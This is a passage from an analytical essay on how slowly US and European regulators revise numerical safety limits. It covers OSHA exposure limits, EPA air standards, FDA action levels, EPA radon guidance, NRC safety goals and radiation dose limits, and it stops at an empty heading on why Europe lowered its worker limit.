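A permissible exposure limit is usually the average concentration of a chemical that a worker may breathe over an eight-hour shift. Congress created OSHA in 1970 and gave it two years to adopt existing federal standards and private consensus standards without notice and comment. OSHA used this authority in 1971 to adopt hundreds of exposure limits at once.

According to OSHA (2019), the current workplace limits come from the 1968 values of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association of workplace health specialists. The Labor Department had already applied that list to federal contractors, so it counted as a federal standard, and OSHA could adopt it without a full rulemaking. After the authority to do this expired, OSHA needed a full rulemaking to change any of the limits.

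In 1978, OSHA cut the workplace limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The Supreme Court threw out the new limit in 1980 because OSHA had not first found that workers faced a "significant risk" at the existing one. OSHA then assessed the risk and adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, nine years after its first attempt. Since the Court's decision, the agency has generally prepared a numerical risk assessment for each health standard.

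By the late 1980s OSHA wanted to update its old limits in bulk. It announced the project in October 1987 and issued a final rule in January 1989, the fastest of the 58 standards GAO reviewed. The rule set or updated limits for more than 400 substances and lowered 212 existing limits, based largely on newer ACGIH values. Unions sued over limits they considered too weak, and industry groups sued over others they considered too strict.

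In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the whole rule. It held that OSHA had not adequately shown, for each substance, that workers faced a significant risk at the existing limit or that the new limit reduced the risk as far as feasible. OSHA went back to enforcing the old limits. Labor Department officials told GAO that the decision discouraged them from combining many limits in one rule again.

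The court had a point, since evidence that one solvent is dangerous does not justify making a factory pay to control another. But proving the case for each substance separately is far too slow for a list this long. Apart from the 1989 update, GAO's 58 standards include health standards for only 11 individual substances. At that pace, OSHA would need more than 500 years to work through the 212 limits it had tried to lower.

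OSHA can issue an emergency standard without the usual procedure, but only if workers face "grave danger", and it must replace the standard with a permanent one within six months. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked five at least in part. The last lowered the limit for asbestos. OSHA estimated that six months of the lower limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but a court found the projection too uncertain. OSHA issued no more emergency standards during the period GAO studied, despite repeated petitions from unions and health groups.

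OSHA publishes evidence that its own limits are out of date. *Permissible Exposure Limits*, a set of tables on its website, lists stricter figures from other bodies beside OSHA's. OSHA's limit for toluene, a solvent in paints and glues, is 200 parts per million. The federal research institute for workplace safety recommends 100, and California's workplace safety agency enforces 10. For trichloroethylene, a carcinogenic degreaser, OSHA's limit is 100 and California's is 25. OSHA took its limits for both chemicals from 1967 standards of the American National Standards Institute, a private body.

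By 2007, ACGIH had lowered its values to 20 parts per million for toluene and 10 for trichloroethylene. For hexane, a solvent that damages nerves, OSHA still uses the 1968 value of 500 parts per million, while ACGIH has lowered its value to 50.

ACGIH can revise its values faster than OSHA because its committees do not have to hold hearings, show that industry can afford a limit, or defend it under OSHA's statute. The values are not binding unless a government adopts them. A lower ACGIH value doesn't prove that OSHA should adopt the same one, because OSHA has to consider feasibility. But employers in California already have to meet a toluene limit one-twentieth of OSHA's, so feasibility probably doesn't explain the whole gap between OSHA's limits and ACGIH's values.

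Employers are free to follow the newer values, but most seem to use OSHA's. *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, reports a survey of the magazine's subscribers in which 85 percent of safety staff used OSHA's limits and 35 percent used ACGIH's. In *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), OSHA asked the public for better ways to manage chemical exposures and update its limits, but most of the old limits are still in force.

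### Fine particles in outdoor air

Fine particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across, much thinner than a human hair, and come from fires, engines, farms and factories. Breathing them is linked to heart attacks and asthma. EPA's limits on them are part of the national ambient air quality standards, which cover six common pollutants. EPA sets these standards by notice and comment, but its statute requires less than OSHA's does. The standards must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that EPA may not consider cost when setting them.

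In 1977 Congress required EPA to complete "a thorough review" of the standards and the science behind them by the end of 1980 and every five years after that, and to make any appropriate revisions. EPA therefore has to justify keeping a number as well as changing one. An independent panel, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, carries out its own review and sends EPA recommendations about a year before each deadline. If EPA departs from them in an important respect, it has to explain why. If EPA misses the deadline, citizens can ask a federal court to order it to finish the review. The D.C. Circuit describes the deadlines as an "action-forcing device" to stop the standards from falling too far behind the science.

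| EPA's decision | Annual limit, in micrograms per cubic metre | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 15 | First limit specifically for fine particles |
| 2006 | 15 | Late review; EPA kept the limit against its advisers' recommendation |
| 2012 | 12 | Late review, finished under a court deadline |
| 2020 | 12 | Late review; advisers disagreed about whether to lower the limit |
| 2024 | 9 | Revision outside the five-year schedule; advisers agreed that 12 was too high |

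In 2006 EPA kept the limit at 15 micrograms, although the advisory committee had recommended 13 or 14. The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back in 2009 because EPA had not adequately explained why that level protected health. EPA signed a rule lowering the limit to 12 in December 2012 and published it the next month, more than 15 years after it had set the first limit.

In 2020 some committee members thought the evidence of harm below 12 micrograms was too uncertain, while others pointed to studies that found harm at those levels. EPA sided with the first group, noting that the average pollution level across the main studies was 13.5 micrograms, above the existing limit.

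President Biden took office a month after that decision, and in June 2021 EPA announced that it would reconsider. It updated its scientific assessment with newer studies and consulted the committee again. This time every member thought the limit should be lowered. A majority favoured 8 to 10 micrograms and a minority favoured 10 to 11. EPA chose 9. The process took 33 months from announcement to final rule, about a third of OSHA's average.

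Industry groups and a coalition of states sued, and the D.C. Circuit heard the case in December 2024. Two months later EPA, under a new administrator appointed by President Trump, asked the court to wait. EPA twice told the judges it planned a new rulemaking to replace the limit. In November 2025 it instead asked them to strike the limit down and called any future rulemaking "irrelevant". Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, explains that such a ruling would have let EPA remove the rule without notice and comment.

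EPA now agreed with the challengers that even a revision outside the five-year schedule needs a "thorough review". It conceded that it had not done one in 2024, because it had looked mainly at new studies. On June 26, 2026, the D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected this reading of the Act, which requires a "thorough" review every five years but does not use that word for earlier revisions. The judges added that requiring a full review each time would stop EPA from responding promptly to new science, contrary to what Congress intended with the five-year schedule. They also held that EPA may not consider costs when it revises a standard, just as it may not when it sets one.

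The states have asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision. In the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, they argue that EPA should take more care with each cut to a limit, because the evidence of harm becomes less certain and the cost of meeting the limit rises. This worry is reasonable for very low limits but less persuasive for the limit of 9 micrograms, because the advisory committee had reviewed the evidence and none of its members thought 12 micrograms was low enough. On August 28, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce announced a similar request from business groups in *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026). Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, reported that the limit of 9 micrograms was still in place on November 17.

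The ruling also helps an administration that wants weaker limits. Brittany Pemberton of the law firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the current EPA, which had wanted to reconsider the 2024 rule, now knows it can do so without a thorough review. The agency would still have to propose a new number, consult the committee and explain why 9 micrograms is stricter than necessary to protect health.

EPA has meanwhile delayed the effects of the limit without changing it. EPA must identify the areas that violate an air standard, and the states must then write plans to clean them up, because the standard doesn't directly order any factory to pollute less. EPA had not identified these areas by the summer of 2026, and health groups and states had sued. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026), a federal court in California ordered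 EPA on July 17 to identify them by February 6, 2027, almost three years after the agency set the new limit.

### What a review clock can force

EPA's limit for lead in outdoor air shows that a review deadline has little effect if nobody enforces it. EPA set the limit at 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 1978 and did not change it for 30 years. Review deadlines passed in 1980, 1985, 1990, 1995, 2000 and 2005. EPA reassessed the science in the 1980s but did not propose a new limit. During the delay, people near smelters were still breathing lead, and scientists were finding damage to children's brains at ever lower exposures. The delay may have seemed harmless because the move to unleaded petrol was removing most of the lead from the air.

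In 2004 an environmental group in Missouri, home of a large lead smelter, sued EPA over the missed reviews. A judge ordered EPA to finish one by autumn 2008, and that October EPA cut the lead limit to 0.15 micrograms, a tenth of the old figure. Because the reviews had a deadline, the group could win by showing that EPA had missed it, without proving that the old limit was wrong.

A court enforcing the review deadline can order EPA to decide but cannot tell it which number to choose. The 2020 review of fine particles satisfied the duty to review but left the limit unchanged. EPA made the largest cut in 2024, though no deadline required it, because new studies had appeared and a new administration wanted to act on them. The review deadline helps explain why EPA had a recent scientific assessment to build on and an expert committee to consult, whereas OSHA has to start much of that work afresh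 for each substance.

The contrast with OSHA is only limited evidence that review deadlines speed up revision. EPA's air standards cover six pollutants, while OSHA has hundreds of limits. EPA also doesn't have to prove that each industry can afford a new standard. Either difference could make EPA faster even without a deadline.

Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 OSHA standards that GAO studied, and those nine took 55 months on average, about half as long as the others. Some of that difference must have other causes, because Congress excused at least three of the nine from steps such as public comment. Lawmakers and judges may also have picked hazards for which the evidence was already strong. Still, EPA officials told GAO that the duty to set and regularly review certain air standards had helped them get the work done.

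Congress has never required OSHA to review its exposure limits at fixed intervals, just as it set no review date for the tonnage triggers in the Clean Air Act. A five-year review requirement alone would probably leave OSHA with hundreds of missed deadlines, since EPA has struggled to keep up with reviews for six pollutants. Some of the experts GAO interviewed proposed that Congress amend the statute to let OSHA update its outdated health limits as a group, relying on industry consensus standards instead of analysing each hazard separately. This would revive a version of the shortcut OSHA used in 1971.

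## Numbers in guidance: food contaminants, radon and reactor safety goals

An agency can avoid a rulemaking as long as OSHA's by publishing a number as guidance. It then needs no hearings or industry-by-industry proof, either to set the number or to change it later. Even so, agencies often leave these numbers unchanged. Two well-known American guidance numbers, for radon in homes and for the risk of living near a nuclear reactor, date from 1986. The FDA once took almost ten years to finalise a figure that it did not change.

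### Why agencies can change guidance without notice and comment

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 exempts interpretive rules and policy statements from notice and comment. The D.C. Circuit narrowed this exemption in 1997, holding that once an agency had settled on an interpretation of its own regulation, it needed notice and comment to change that interpretation significantly.

The Supreme Court removed the restriction in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). The Labor Department had advised in 2006 that mortgage-loan officers were exempt from overtime pay, then withdrew the advice in 2010 without asking for public comment, and the lenders' trade association sued. All nine justices sided with the department, because the Act defines rulemaking to include writing, amending and repealing a rule. Since an agency can issue an interpretive rule without public comment, it can also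 change one that way.

In return, the agency's guidance lacks legal force. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rules That Agency Interpretive Rules Are Not Subject to Notice-and-Comment* (2015), a law firm's note on the case, stressed that interpretive rules lack the "force and effect of law". Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but doubted that this protected the public much. Courts at the time deferred to an agency's reading of its own regulations, so an interpretation could bind people in practice without public comment. The Court has since narrowed that deference.

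### The aflatoxin action level

American food law bans the sale of "adulterated" food, including food with a harmful amount of a contaminant, but the statute doesn't specify the amount for most contaminants. The FDA therefore publishes action levels, the concentrations at which it may take a seller to court. Aflatoxin, a poison made by a mould that grows on corn, damages the liver and can cause cancer. An FDA oral history gives its action level for corn in the 1980s as 20 parts per billion.

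The action level of 20 parts per billion can act as a limit for farmers, whatever its legal status, even if they never meet an inspector. A grain buyer who accepts a load at 30 parts per billion risks having the FDA seize it, so buyers test corn on arrival and reject loads above the action level or pay less for them.

The FDA could also change the number quickly. In January 1981, after a bad harvest, it let farmers in three southern states sell corn with up to 100 parts per billion as feed for mature livestock. The Community Nutrition Institute, a consumer group, and others sued, arguing that the FDA had to set formal tolerances, which are binding limits that the agency can adopt only through a much more demanding procedure.

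The parties first disputed one sentence of the statute, which says the government "shall promulgate regulations" limiting a contaminant "to such extent as he finds necessary". The consumer group relied on "shall", while the FDA relied on "as he finds necessary". The Justice Department's brief, *Young v. Community Nutrition Institute*, argued that for nearly 50 years the FDA had read the law as letting it prosecute individual cases instead of setting tolerances. In *Young v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1986), the Supreme Court accepted the FDA's reading and sent the case back to the D.C. Circuit.

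That court still had to decide whether the FDA should have put its action levels through notice and comment. According to Casebriefs' *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young*, the FDA argued that they were interpretive rules and general statements of policy. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in 1987. Under the FDA's own regulation, food above an action level would count as adulterated, which left officials no room for judgment. The FDA also expected producers to obtain exceptions, which they would not need if the levels were not binding.

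Judge Kenneth Starr dissented on this point. The FDA still had to prove in court that the corn was adulterated, and could not win just by showing that it contained more than 20 parts per billion of aflatoxin. Starr thought that a number with no weight in court was not a rule. The majority cared more about how the agency used the number. Their view seems closer to a farmer's experience, since few farmers would fight a seizure in court.

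But an agency can satisfy the majority's test largely by softening its language. In 1988 the FDA announced that action levels did not bind the courts, the public or the agency itself, and it later rewrote its regulation to match. It kept the figure of 20 parts per billion. More recent action levels, such as those in FDA (2025) on lead in baby food, are concentrations at which the agency "may" regard food as adulterated. Buyers still have much the same reason to respect the number.

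### Ten years for apple juice

The FDA has less freedom to issue guidance than the Administrative Procedure Act alone would give it. A 1997 statute generally requires it to let the public take part before it puts important guidance into effect, so it publishes a draft and collects comments. It does not have to answer them as it would for a rule, or hold a hearing. Three recent action levels for children's food and drink still took from just under two years (lead) to almost ten (apple juice) to go from draft to final.

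| Contaminant and food | Action level, in parts per billion | Draft | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inorganic arsenic in apple juice | 10 | July 2013 | June 2023 |
| Inorganic arsenic in infant rice cereal | 100 | April 2016 | August 2020 |
| Lead in processed baby food | 10 or 20, depending on the food | January 2023 | January 2025 |

The FDA took about three times as long to finalize its action level for apple juice as OSHA takes, on average, to get from proposal to final rule (39 months). Three action levels are too few to show that guidance is usually slow, but they do show that an exemption from notice and comment doesn't make it quick. The National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Inorganic Arsenic in Apple Juice* (2023) notes that the final level was the same as the draft level, and the FDA also kept its draft figures for rice cereal and lead.

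The delays probably did less harm than the dates suggest, because companies had begun to reduce contamination before the guidance was final. FDA (2023) reported that a growing share of apple juice samples contained less than 5 parts per billion of inorganic arsenic, or even less than 3. For infant rice cereal, the share of samples at or below 100 parts per billion rose from 36 percent in 2011–2013 to 76 percent in 2018, two years before the FDA finalised that level. Publicity about arsenic may explain some of this improvement, but manufacturers can also learn from a draft what level the agency is considering. For apple juice, 10 parts per billion seems to have already been a lenient standard by 2023, when many producers were well below it.

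The FDA took less than two years to finalize its action levels for lead in baby food. Covington's *FDA Finalizes Action Levels for Lead in Processed Food* (2025) lists 10 parts per billion for most baby foods, including fruit, yogurt and mixtures, and 20 for dry infant cereals and single-ingredient root vegetables. *FDA Acts on Final Action Levels for Lead in Baby Food* (Trigg and Lenz, 2025) explains that the levels took effect immediately, but that the FDA will weigh several factors before acting against any product.

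Litigants and state legislatures can give the levels more force than that. Parents were already suing baby food makers over heavy metals, and Morrison Foerster's *FDA Issues Action Levels for Lead in Baby Food* (2025) warned companies that the guidance could affect their recipes and testing as well as those lawsuits. A California law also requires baby food makers to publish their test results. If the FDA has set an action level for the metal tested, they must also put a scannable code on the label, so the FDA's guidance triggers a binding duty under state law.

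In July 2026 the FDA still listed the apple juice guidance and the lead guidance as final. It describes its programme for reducing metals in children's food as "iterative", which implies lower levels later, but no statute sets a date for the next round.

Outsiders have little power to make an agency set a number. In the 1980s the National Wildlife Federation wanted the FDA to set a level for dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, in Great Lakes fish. The FDA refused, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the refusal in December 1986, according to the case summary in ELR's *National Wildlife Fed'n v. Secretary of Health & Human Servs*. The Missouri group that later forced EPA to revisit its limit on lead in air could show a judge that the agency had missed a deadline. The federation had to argue that the FDA was wrong about the need for a number, which is a much harder case to win.

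### Radon at 4 picocuries per litre

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into buildings from soil and rock and causes lung cancer. EPA cannot order people to remove it from their homes, so it offers advice. Its action level, first published in 1986, is 4 picocuries per litre of air, which means about nine radon atoms decay each minute in every litre.

EPA's radon figure reflects what most homes could achieve, not a judgment about what is safe. An early EPA guide for householders urged people to reduce radon as far as possible, and explained that most homes could get down to about 4 picocuries per litre but that going lower might be difficult and sometimes impossible. EPA later estimated that, among people who breathed air at this level all their lives, about 7 in 1,000 who had never smoked would get lung cancer, compared with 62 in 1,000 smokers. In the 1987 case on colour additives, by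 contrast, a court stopped the FDA from approving a dye with an estimated lifetime risk of 1 in 19 billion.

The ASHRAE Journal (1990), a magazine for heating and ventilation engineers, reported that other federal agencies and private organisations had told Congress that EPA's action level for radon was too high, and that Congress had instructed EPA to "de-emphasize" it. Congress had already set a far more ambitious goal in the Indoor Radon Abatement Act of 1988. According to *Standards and Regulations*, the goal is for indoor air eventually to be as free of radon as outdoor air, which typically contains about a tenth of EPA's level. The Act also required EPA to publish a series of action levels with the risk at each, so that householders would not assume that anything below a single figure was safe.

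EPA had until June 1989 to update its guide but didn't publish the new edition until 1992. It still advised people to fix their homes if radon reached 4 picocuries per liter. EPA kept that advice in the 2016 edition, thirty years after the first edition, but also suggested that owners consider acting at levels between 2 and 4.

In 2009 the World Health Organization recommended a lower reference level of 100 becquerels per cubic metre, or about 2.7 picocuries per litre. It advises countries that cannot reach this to choose a level no higher than 300 becquerels, about 8 picocuries. EPA's level of 4 picocuries per litre is within the range the organisation tolerates but above the level it prefers. There is a reasonable case for keeping 4, since lower concentrations are harder to measure with a short test and harder to achieve in some houses. But EPA originally justified the number by what was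 achievable, and householders have learned a good deal about fans and sealed floors since 1986.

Even a nonbinding number can become hard to change once enough people rely on it. EPA's radon number has lasted partly because so many others have adopted it. Home buyers ask sellers to install a fan if a test finds 4 picocuries or more. The federal housing department requires radon work at the same level in apartment buildings whose mortgages it insures. If EPA lowered its number, these users would have to change their contracts and rules or explain why they were keeping an outdated figure.

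After the first update, the 1988 Act requires EPA to revise its guide only "as necessary", which sets no enforceable deadline.

### The reactor safety goals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, must ensure "adequate protection" of the public. For decades, nobody had defined that standard numerically. Shortly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a standing committee of experts advised the NRC to set quantitative safety goals. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes what followed.

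The NRC published a proposal in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years and adopted the final policy statement in August 1986. That was more than seven years after the committee's advice, not much less than the average OSHA standard takes. The statement contains two numerical objectives:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
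- For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Reactor designers have turned these percentages into absolute risks. If about 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, 0.1 percent of that is 5 in 10 million. The corresponding figure for cancer is 2 in a million. Because each goal is a fraction of other risks, the permitted risk should in principle fall as those risks do, without anyone amending the policy. But this works only if designers recalculate the absolute figures from time to time.

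The NRC chose 0.1 percent as low enough that a plant's neighbours would have no special reason to worry. It did not claim that a risk of 0.2 percent would be significant. It told its staff that the goals could not replace its regulations or be the sole basis for a licence. In 1990 it repeated that estimates of accident risk were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

The goals began as aspirations but gained influence. Since 1995 the NRC has used them to screen proposals to make owners of existing plants pay for improvements beyond what adequate protection requires. In 2020 the commissioners described their policy on the goals as providing "an acceptable minimum safety standard for new reactors".

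The policy statement also included a guideline that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The NRC found it could not use this guideline. The statement did not define a large release, and after several years of work on a definition, NRC staff concluded in 1993 that any workable one would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the 0.1 percent goals it was supposed to support. The commissioners agreed to end the work but left the guideline in the statement.

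In 2000, NRC staff proposed deleting the guideline from the policy and adding two figures the agency already used: less than one chance in 10,000 a year of severe damage to the reactor core, and less than one in 100,000 a year of a large early release. The commissioners approved the idea but rejected the finished text in April 2001, preferring to wait for a more significant revision once other work had progressed. That revision had not come by August 2025, when the NRC published its history of the policy.

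The 2011 Fukushima accident gave the NRC another reason to reconsider its goals. The goals cover only deaths, but the accident contaminated land and forced people from their homes. In 2012 most members of the NRC's expert committee supported exploring a broader policy on economic harm. The commissioners chose instead to update their guidance on weighing costs and benefits.

The NRC did, however, introduce its working figures for core damage and early releases through lower-level guidance, which its staff could revise without reopening the main policy. The agency therefore learned more than its unchanged policy statement suggests. It is still odd for an agency to keep a guideline in its central safety policy for more than thirty years after its staff found it unworkable, when five commissioners could remove it by a vote.

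The procedure cannot explain this, since the NRC (2026) revised another policy statement, on enforcement, on February 27, 2026, with effect from the same day and without inviting comments. The safety goals may now be revised too, as part of a broader revision. An executive order of May 2025 requires a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and guidance, as the agency explained in a separate rulemaking notice in April (NRC, 2026). The NRC's *Commission Policy Statements* still listed the safety goals in August 2026.

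### "Below regulatory concern"

The NRC's other well-known attempt to define an acceptable risk lasted about a year. In January 1986 Congress gave the agency six months to set standards for exempting waste with too little radioactivity to need regulation (U.S. Code, *Radioactive waste below regulatory concern*). The NRC issued a first statement that August. On July 3, 1990, it published a much wider policy in the Federal Register (1990), which covered consumer products, recycled metal and the sites of closed nuclear plants as well as waste.

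Under the policy, the NRC would generally exempt a practice if the people it exposed most received an average radiation dose of less than 10 millirem a year, or less than 1 millirem if the practice spread radioactive material widely, as consumer products do. The doses to everyone exposed also had to total less than 1,000 person-rem a year, which is what 100,000 people would receive at 10 millirem each. The NRC expected this total to cause less than one death a year. A practice that exceeded these figures could still get an exemption after a fuller analysis.

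The NRC justified 10 millirem by pointing to risks that people already accept. Someone in Denver receives 60 to 70 millirem a year more than someone in Washington, because natural radiation is stronger there, and hardly anyone considers this when choosing where to live. A return flight across the country adds about 5 millirem. The NRC assumed that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level, and calculated that 10 millirem a year for life would give a person about a 4 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer.

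This was a candid way to set a threshold, but it gave opponents several arguments. The NRC noted in its own statement that EPA and the FDA had treated a lifetime risk of 1 in a million as insignificant, and the NRC's figure was about 350 times higher. Living in Denver also does not show that a person would agree to have radioactive waste in the local landfill. People get something in return for living in Denver or taking a flight, while most of the savings from the policy would go to the nuclear industry.

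*Below Regulatory Concern* (Geer, 1991), a law review note arguing that the NRC had exceeded its powers, describes the reaction. The agency's experts had recommended a total of 100 person-rem, in line with international advice, and one commissioner objected publicly to the higher figure. Senator George Mitchell warned that up to 30 percent of the radioactive waste from commercial nuclear plants could end up in ordinary landfills. Maine, Minnesota, Vermont, Iowa and Pennsylvania banned the practice. Maine also joined Public Citizen and 28 other groups in a lawsuit complaining that the public had no chance to comment on the draft.

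The NRC had promised to take comments on each later rule that used the policy, but at that stage people could argue only about how to apply the dose figures. A letter from the chairman of the NRC (1990) shows that by September 1990 the House of Representatives was considering two bills to let states regulate waste that the NRC had exempted.

The NRC formally withdrew the policy in 1993, after retreating from it in stages (NRC 1993). In February 1991 it stopped acting on requests to exempt waste and began talks with the affected groups, and in July it suspended the whole policy. The talks ended in December because the NRC could not get all the groups to take part. Congress revoked both the 1986 and 1990 statements in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, and let states regulate any low-level waste that the NRC might exempt in future.

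Congress could have revoked a binding rule just as completely, as it did with OSHA's rule on repetitive strain injuries. But the NRC would generally have needed notice and comment to suspend a binding rule indefinitely, while it needed only an announcement to suspend this policy. Most exemptions also required a further rule before companies could use them, so few businesses could have come to depend on the 10-millirem figure in its first year, and the policy had few defenders with much to lose.

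The radon level survived and the NRC's number did not, even though radon is the larger risk. By the two agencies' estimates, breathing radon at 4 picocuries is about twenty times as dangerous for a person who never smoked as receiving 10 millirem a year. But radon comes from the ground, and EPA uses its number to urge people to reduce it. The NRC's number would have allowed companies to stop controlling material they had produced, so opponents had someone to blame.

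Congress left the NRC's power to exempt materials intact. In 1997, after notice and comment, the agency adopted a binding limit of 25 millirem a year for the sites of closed nuclear facilities, with a duty to reduce doses further where reasonable. The limit was two and a half times the dose in the policy that Congress had revoked.

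## Radiation dose limits in American rules and European directives

Governments that regulate radiation mostly take their advice from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists whose recommendations are not binding. It issued general recommendations in 1977, 1990 and 2007. The United States sets its dose limits in an agency rule, Part 20 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, while the European Union sets them in directives, the closest thing it has to statutes. Both received the same advice at the same time, so any difference in how soon they acted must have another cause.

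This comparison is close to an experiment, though a small one, and it suggests that formal difficulty did not decide the outcome. The NRC's rules are formally easier to revise, and it lowered the limit for the public several years before the Europeans did. But the Europeans also lowered the limit for workers, which the NRC never did.

### Sieverts and the two ideas behind the limits

The sievert measures how much harm a dose of radiation is likely to do. Physicists take the energy that each kilogram of tissue absorbs and weight it for the type of radiation, since some types do more damage, and for the organs exposed, since some develop cancer more readily. The result, called the effective dose, lets a regulator add the dose from radioactive dust in the lungs to the dose from gamma rays outside the body. American rules use an older unit, the rem, which equals 10 millisieverts, so a millirem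 is a hundredth of a millisievert. An average American receives about 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources.

Radiation causes burns and other tissue damage only above a threshold dose, so a limit below that threshold prevents such damage completely. Cancer is harder to regulate because most regulators assume that any dose adds some risk, in proportion to its size. This assumption is called the linear no-threshold model. The NRC currently uses a risk of fatal cancer of about 5 percent per sievert. At that rate, someone who received 50 millisieverts a year for 40 years would have an added risk of about 10 percent, and someone who received 20 millisieverts a year over the same period would have an added risk of about 4 percent.

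Researchers cannot check the model directly at low doses. If 10,000 people each received 10 millisieverts, the model predicts five cancer deaths on top of the roughly 2,000 that would occur anyway. The ICRP considers the evidence that risk is proportional to dose considerable but not decisive, and acknowledges that below about 100 millisieverts ordinary variation in cancer rates increasingly hides any effect.

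Regulators require doses to be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), as well as under the limit, on the assumption that every dose carries some risk. A nuclear plant whose workers receive 10 millisieverts a year must add shielding if it could reasonably reduce their doses to 5, even though the limit is 50. The ICRP recommended a version of this duty in 1959 and now calls it optimisation.

### The American rule

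The NRC's limits in 1977 dated from the 1950s and 1960s. A worker could receive up to 30 millisieverts in a quarter, subject to a cap on the total dose since age 18, and a member of the public could receive 5 millisieverts a year. The ICRP's 1977 recommendations introduced effective dose and a simple annual limit of 50 millisieverts for workers. The NRC sought public comment on a revision in 1980, published a proposal in January 1986 and issued the final rule in May 1991. Compliance became mandatory in January 1994, almost 17 years after the ICRP's recommendations.

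The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) changed its advice twice before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished its rule in 1991. In 1985 the ICRP lowered its main recommended limit for the public from 5 millisieverts a year to 1, and the NRC had time to include the new figure. In November 1990 the ICRP also lowered its limit for workers to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year. Longer study of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had raised the ICRP's estimate of the cancer risk several times over. The NRC was six months from finishing its rule and kept its limit for workers at 50 millisieverts a year, citing its regulatory experience.

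The decision was understandable, because changing the worker limit would probably have meant publishing a new proposal after more than a decade of work. But it weakened the rule's justification. The NRC says it chose the worker limit so that the risk of death from radiation would roughly match the risk of death in other industries, and the new estimates put the radiation risk at any given dose considerably higher.

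NRC staff began another update in 2002, and the commissioners told them to follow the ICRP's work on its next recommendations. The ICRP published these in 2007, keeping the 1990 dose limits but updating the methods for calculating doses. In December 2008 the staff recommended aligning Part 20 with them. The commissioners agreed to develop the technical basis for a revision, but in 2012 they refused to let the staff prepare a case for a lower worker limit. They also refused to replace the rem with the sievert.

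In July 2014 the NRC asked for public comment on what remained of the plan. It received 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters, and most commenters doubted that the safety benefits would justify the costs. The NRC abandoned the revision in December 2016 as part of a wider review of its priorities, concluding that the existing rule still gave adequate protection. The staff had worked on the update, with interruptions, for more than 14 years.

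### The European directives

The Euratom Treaty of 1957 created a European community for nuclear energy, which now shares the EU's institutions. The treaty requires basic safety standards to protect workers and the public from radiation. The European Commission drafts the standards after consulting a group of scientific experts from the member states, usually called the Article 31 group. The European Parliament gives an opinion but cannot block the text. The Council of national ministers then adopts the standards by qualified majority, so no single country has a veto. Each member state then writes them into national law.

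The Council put the ICRP's 1977 system into a directive in July 1980 and amended it in 1984. Britain applied its national version from January 1986. The next major directive, 96/29/Euratom of May 1996, followed the ICRP's 1990 advice. The directive limited workers to 100 millisieverts over five years, with no more than 50 in one year, and cut the limit for the public from 5 millisieverts a year to 1.

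Member states had until May 2000 to adopt the 1996 directive. Britain applied the new limits in January 2000, Germany followed in August 2001, and France did not issue its decree for workers until 2003. All three went beyond the directive by making 20 millisieverts a year the normal limit for workers.

Directive 2013/59/Euratom, adopted in December 2013, made 20 millisieverts a year the European norm for workers. A national authority may still allow up to 50 millisieverts in a year in special circumstances, if the five-year average stays within 20. The directive also cut the annual limit for the lens of the eye from 150 millisieverts to 20, because the ICRP had concluded in 2011 that cataracts form at much lower doses than it had thought. Member states had until February 2018 to write the directive into national law. Britain met the deadline, France and Germany were some months late, and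 Italy issued its decree only in July 2020, after the European Commission had taken it to court.

| ICRP advice | Time until the European limit applied | Time until the American limit applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1977: effective dose; 50 millisieverts a year for workers | About 9 years (Britain, 1986) | Almost 17 years (1994) |
| 1985: 1 millisievert a year for the public | About 15 years (deadline of May 2000) | About 9 years (1994) |
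| 1990: average of 20 millisieverts a year for workers | Between 9 and 10 years (deadline of May 2000) | Not adopted |
| 2007: same dose limits, new methods of calculation | About 11 years (deadline of February 2018) | Dropped in 2016; proposed as an option in 2026 |
| 2011: 20 millisieverts a year for the lens of the eye | Almost 7 years (deadline of February 2018) | Not adopted; limit still 150 |

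Most of Europe's changes to its dose limits took longer than the average OSHA standard takes to complete, and France took more than 12 years to adopt the 1990 limit for workers.

Timing explains part of the pattern. The NRC could adopt the 1985 advice fairly easily because it was already revising its rules when the advice arrived. The Europeans had just finished a revision and waited for the next. In 2011 the positions were reversed for the eye limit, because the Council had not yet adopted its new directive. A revision already under way can include new advice with little extra work, unless it is almost finished. Advice that arrives then or just afterwards may wait a decade or more. But timing cannot explain why the NRC left the worker limit unchanged for the next 35 years.

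### Why Europe lowered the worker limit

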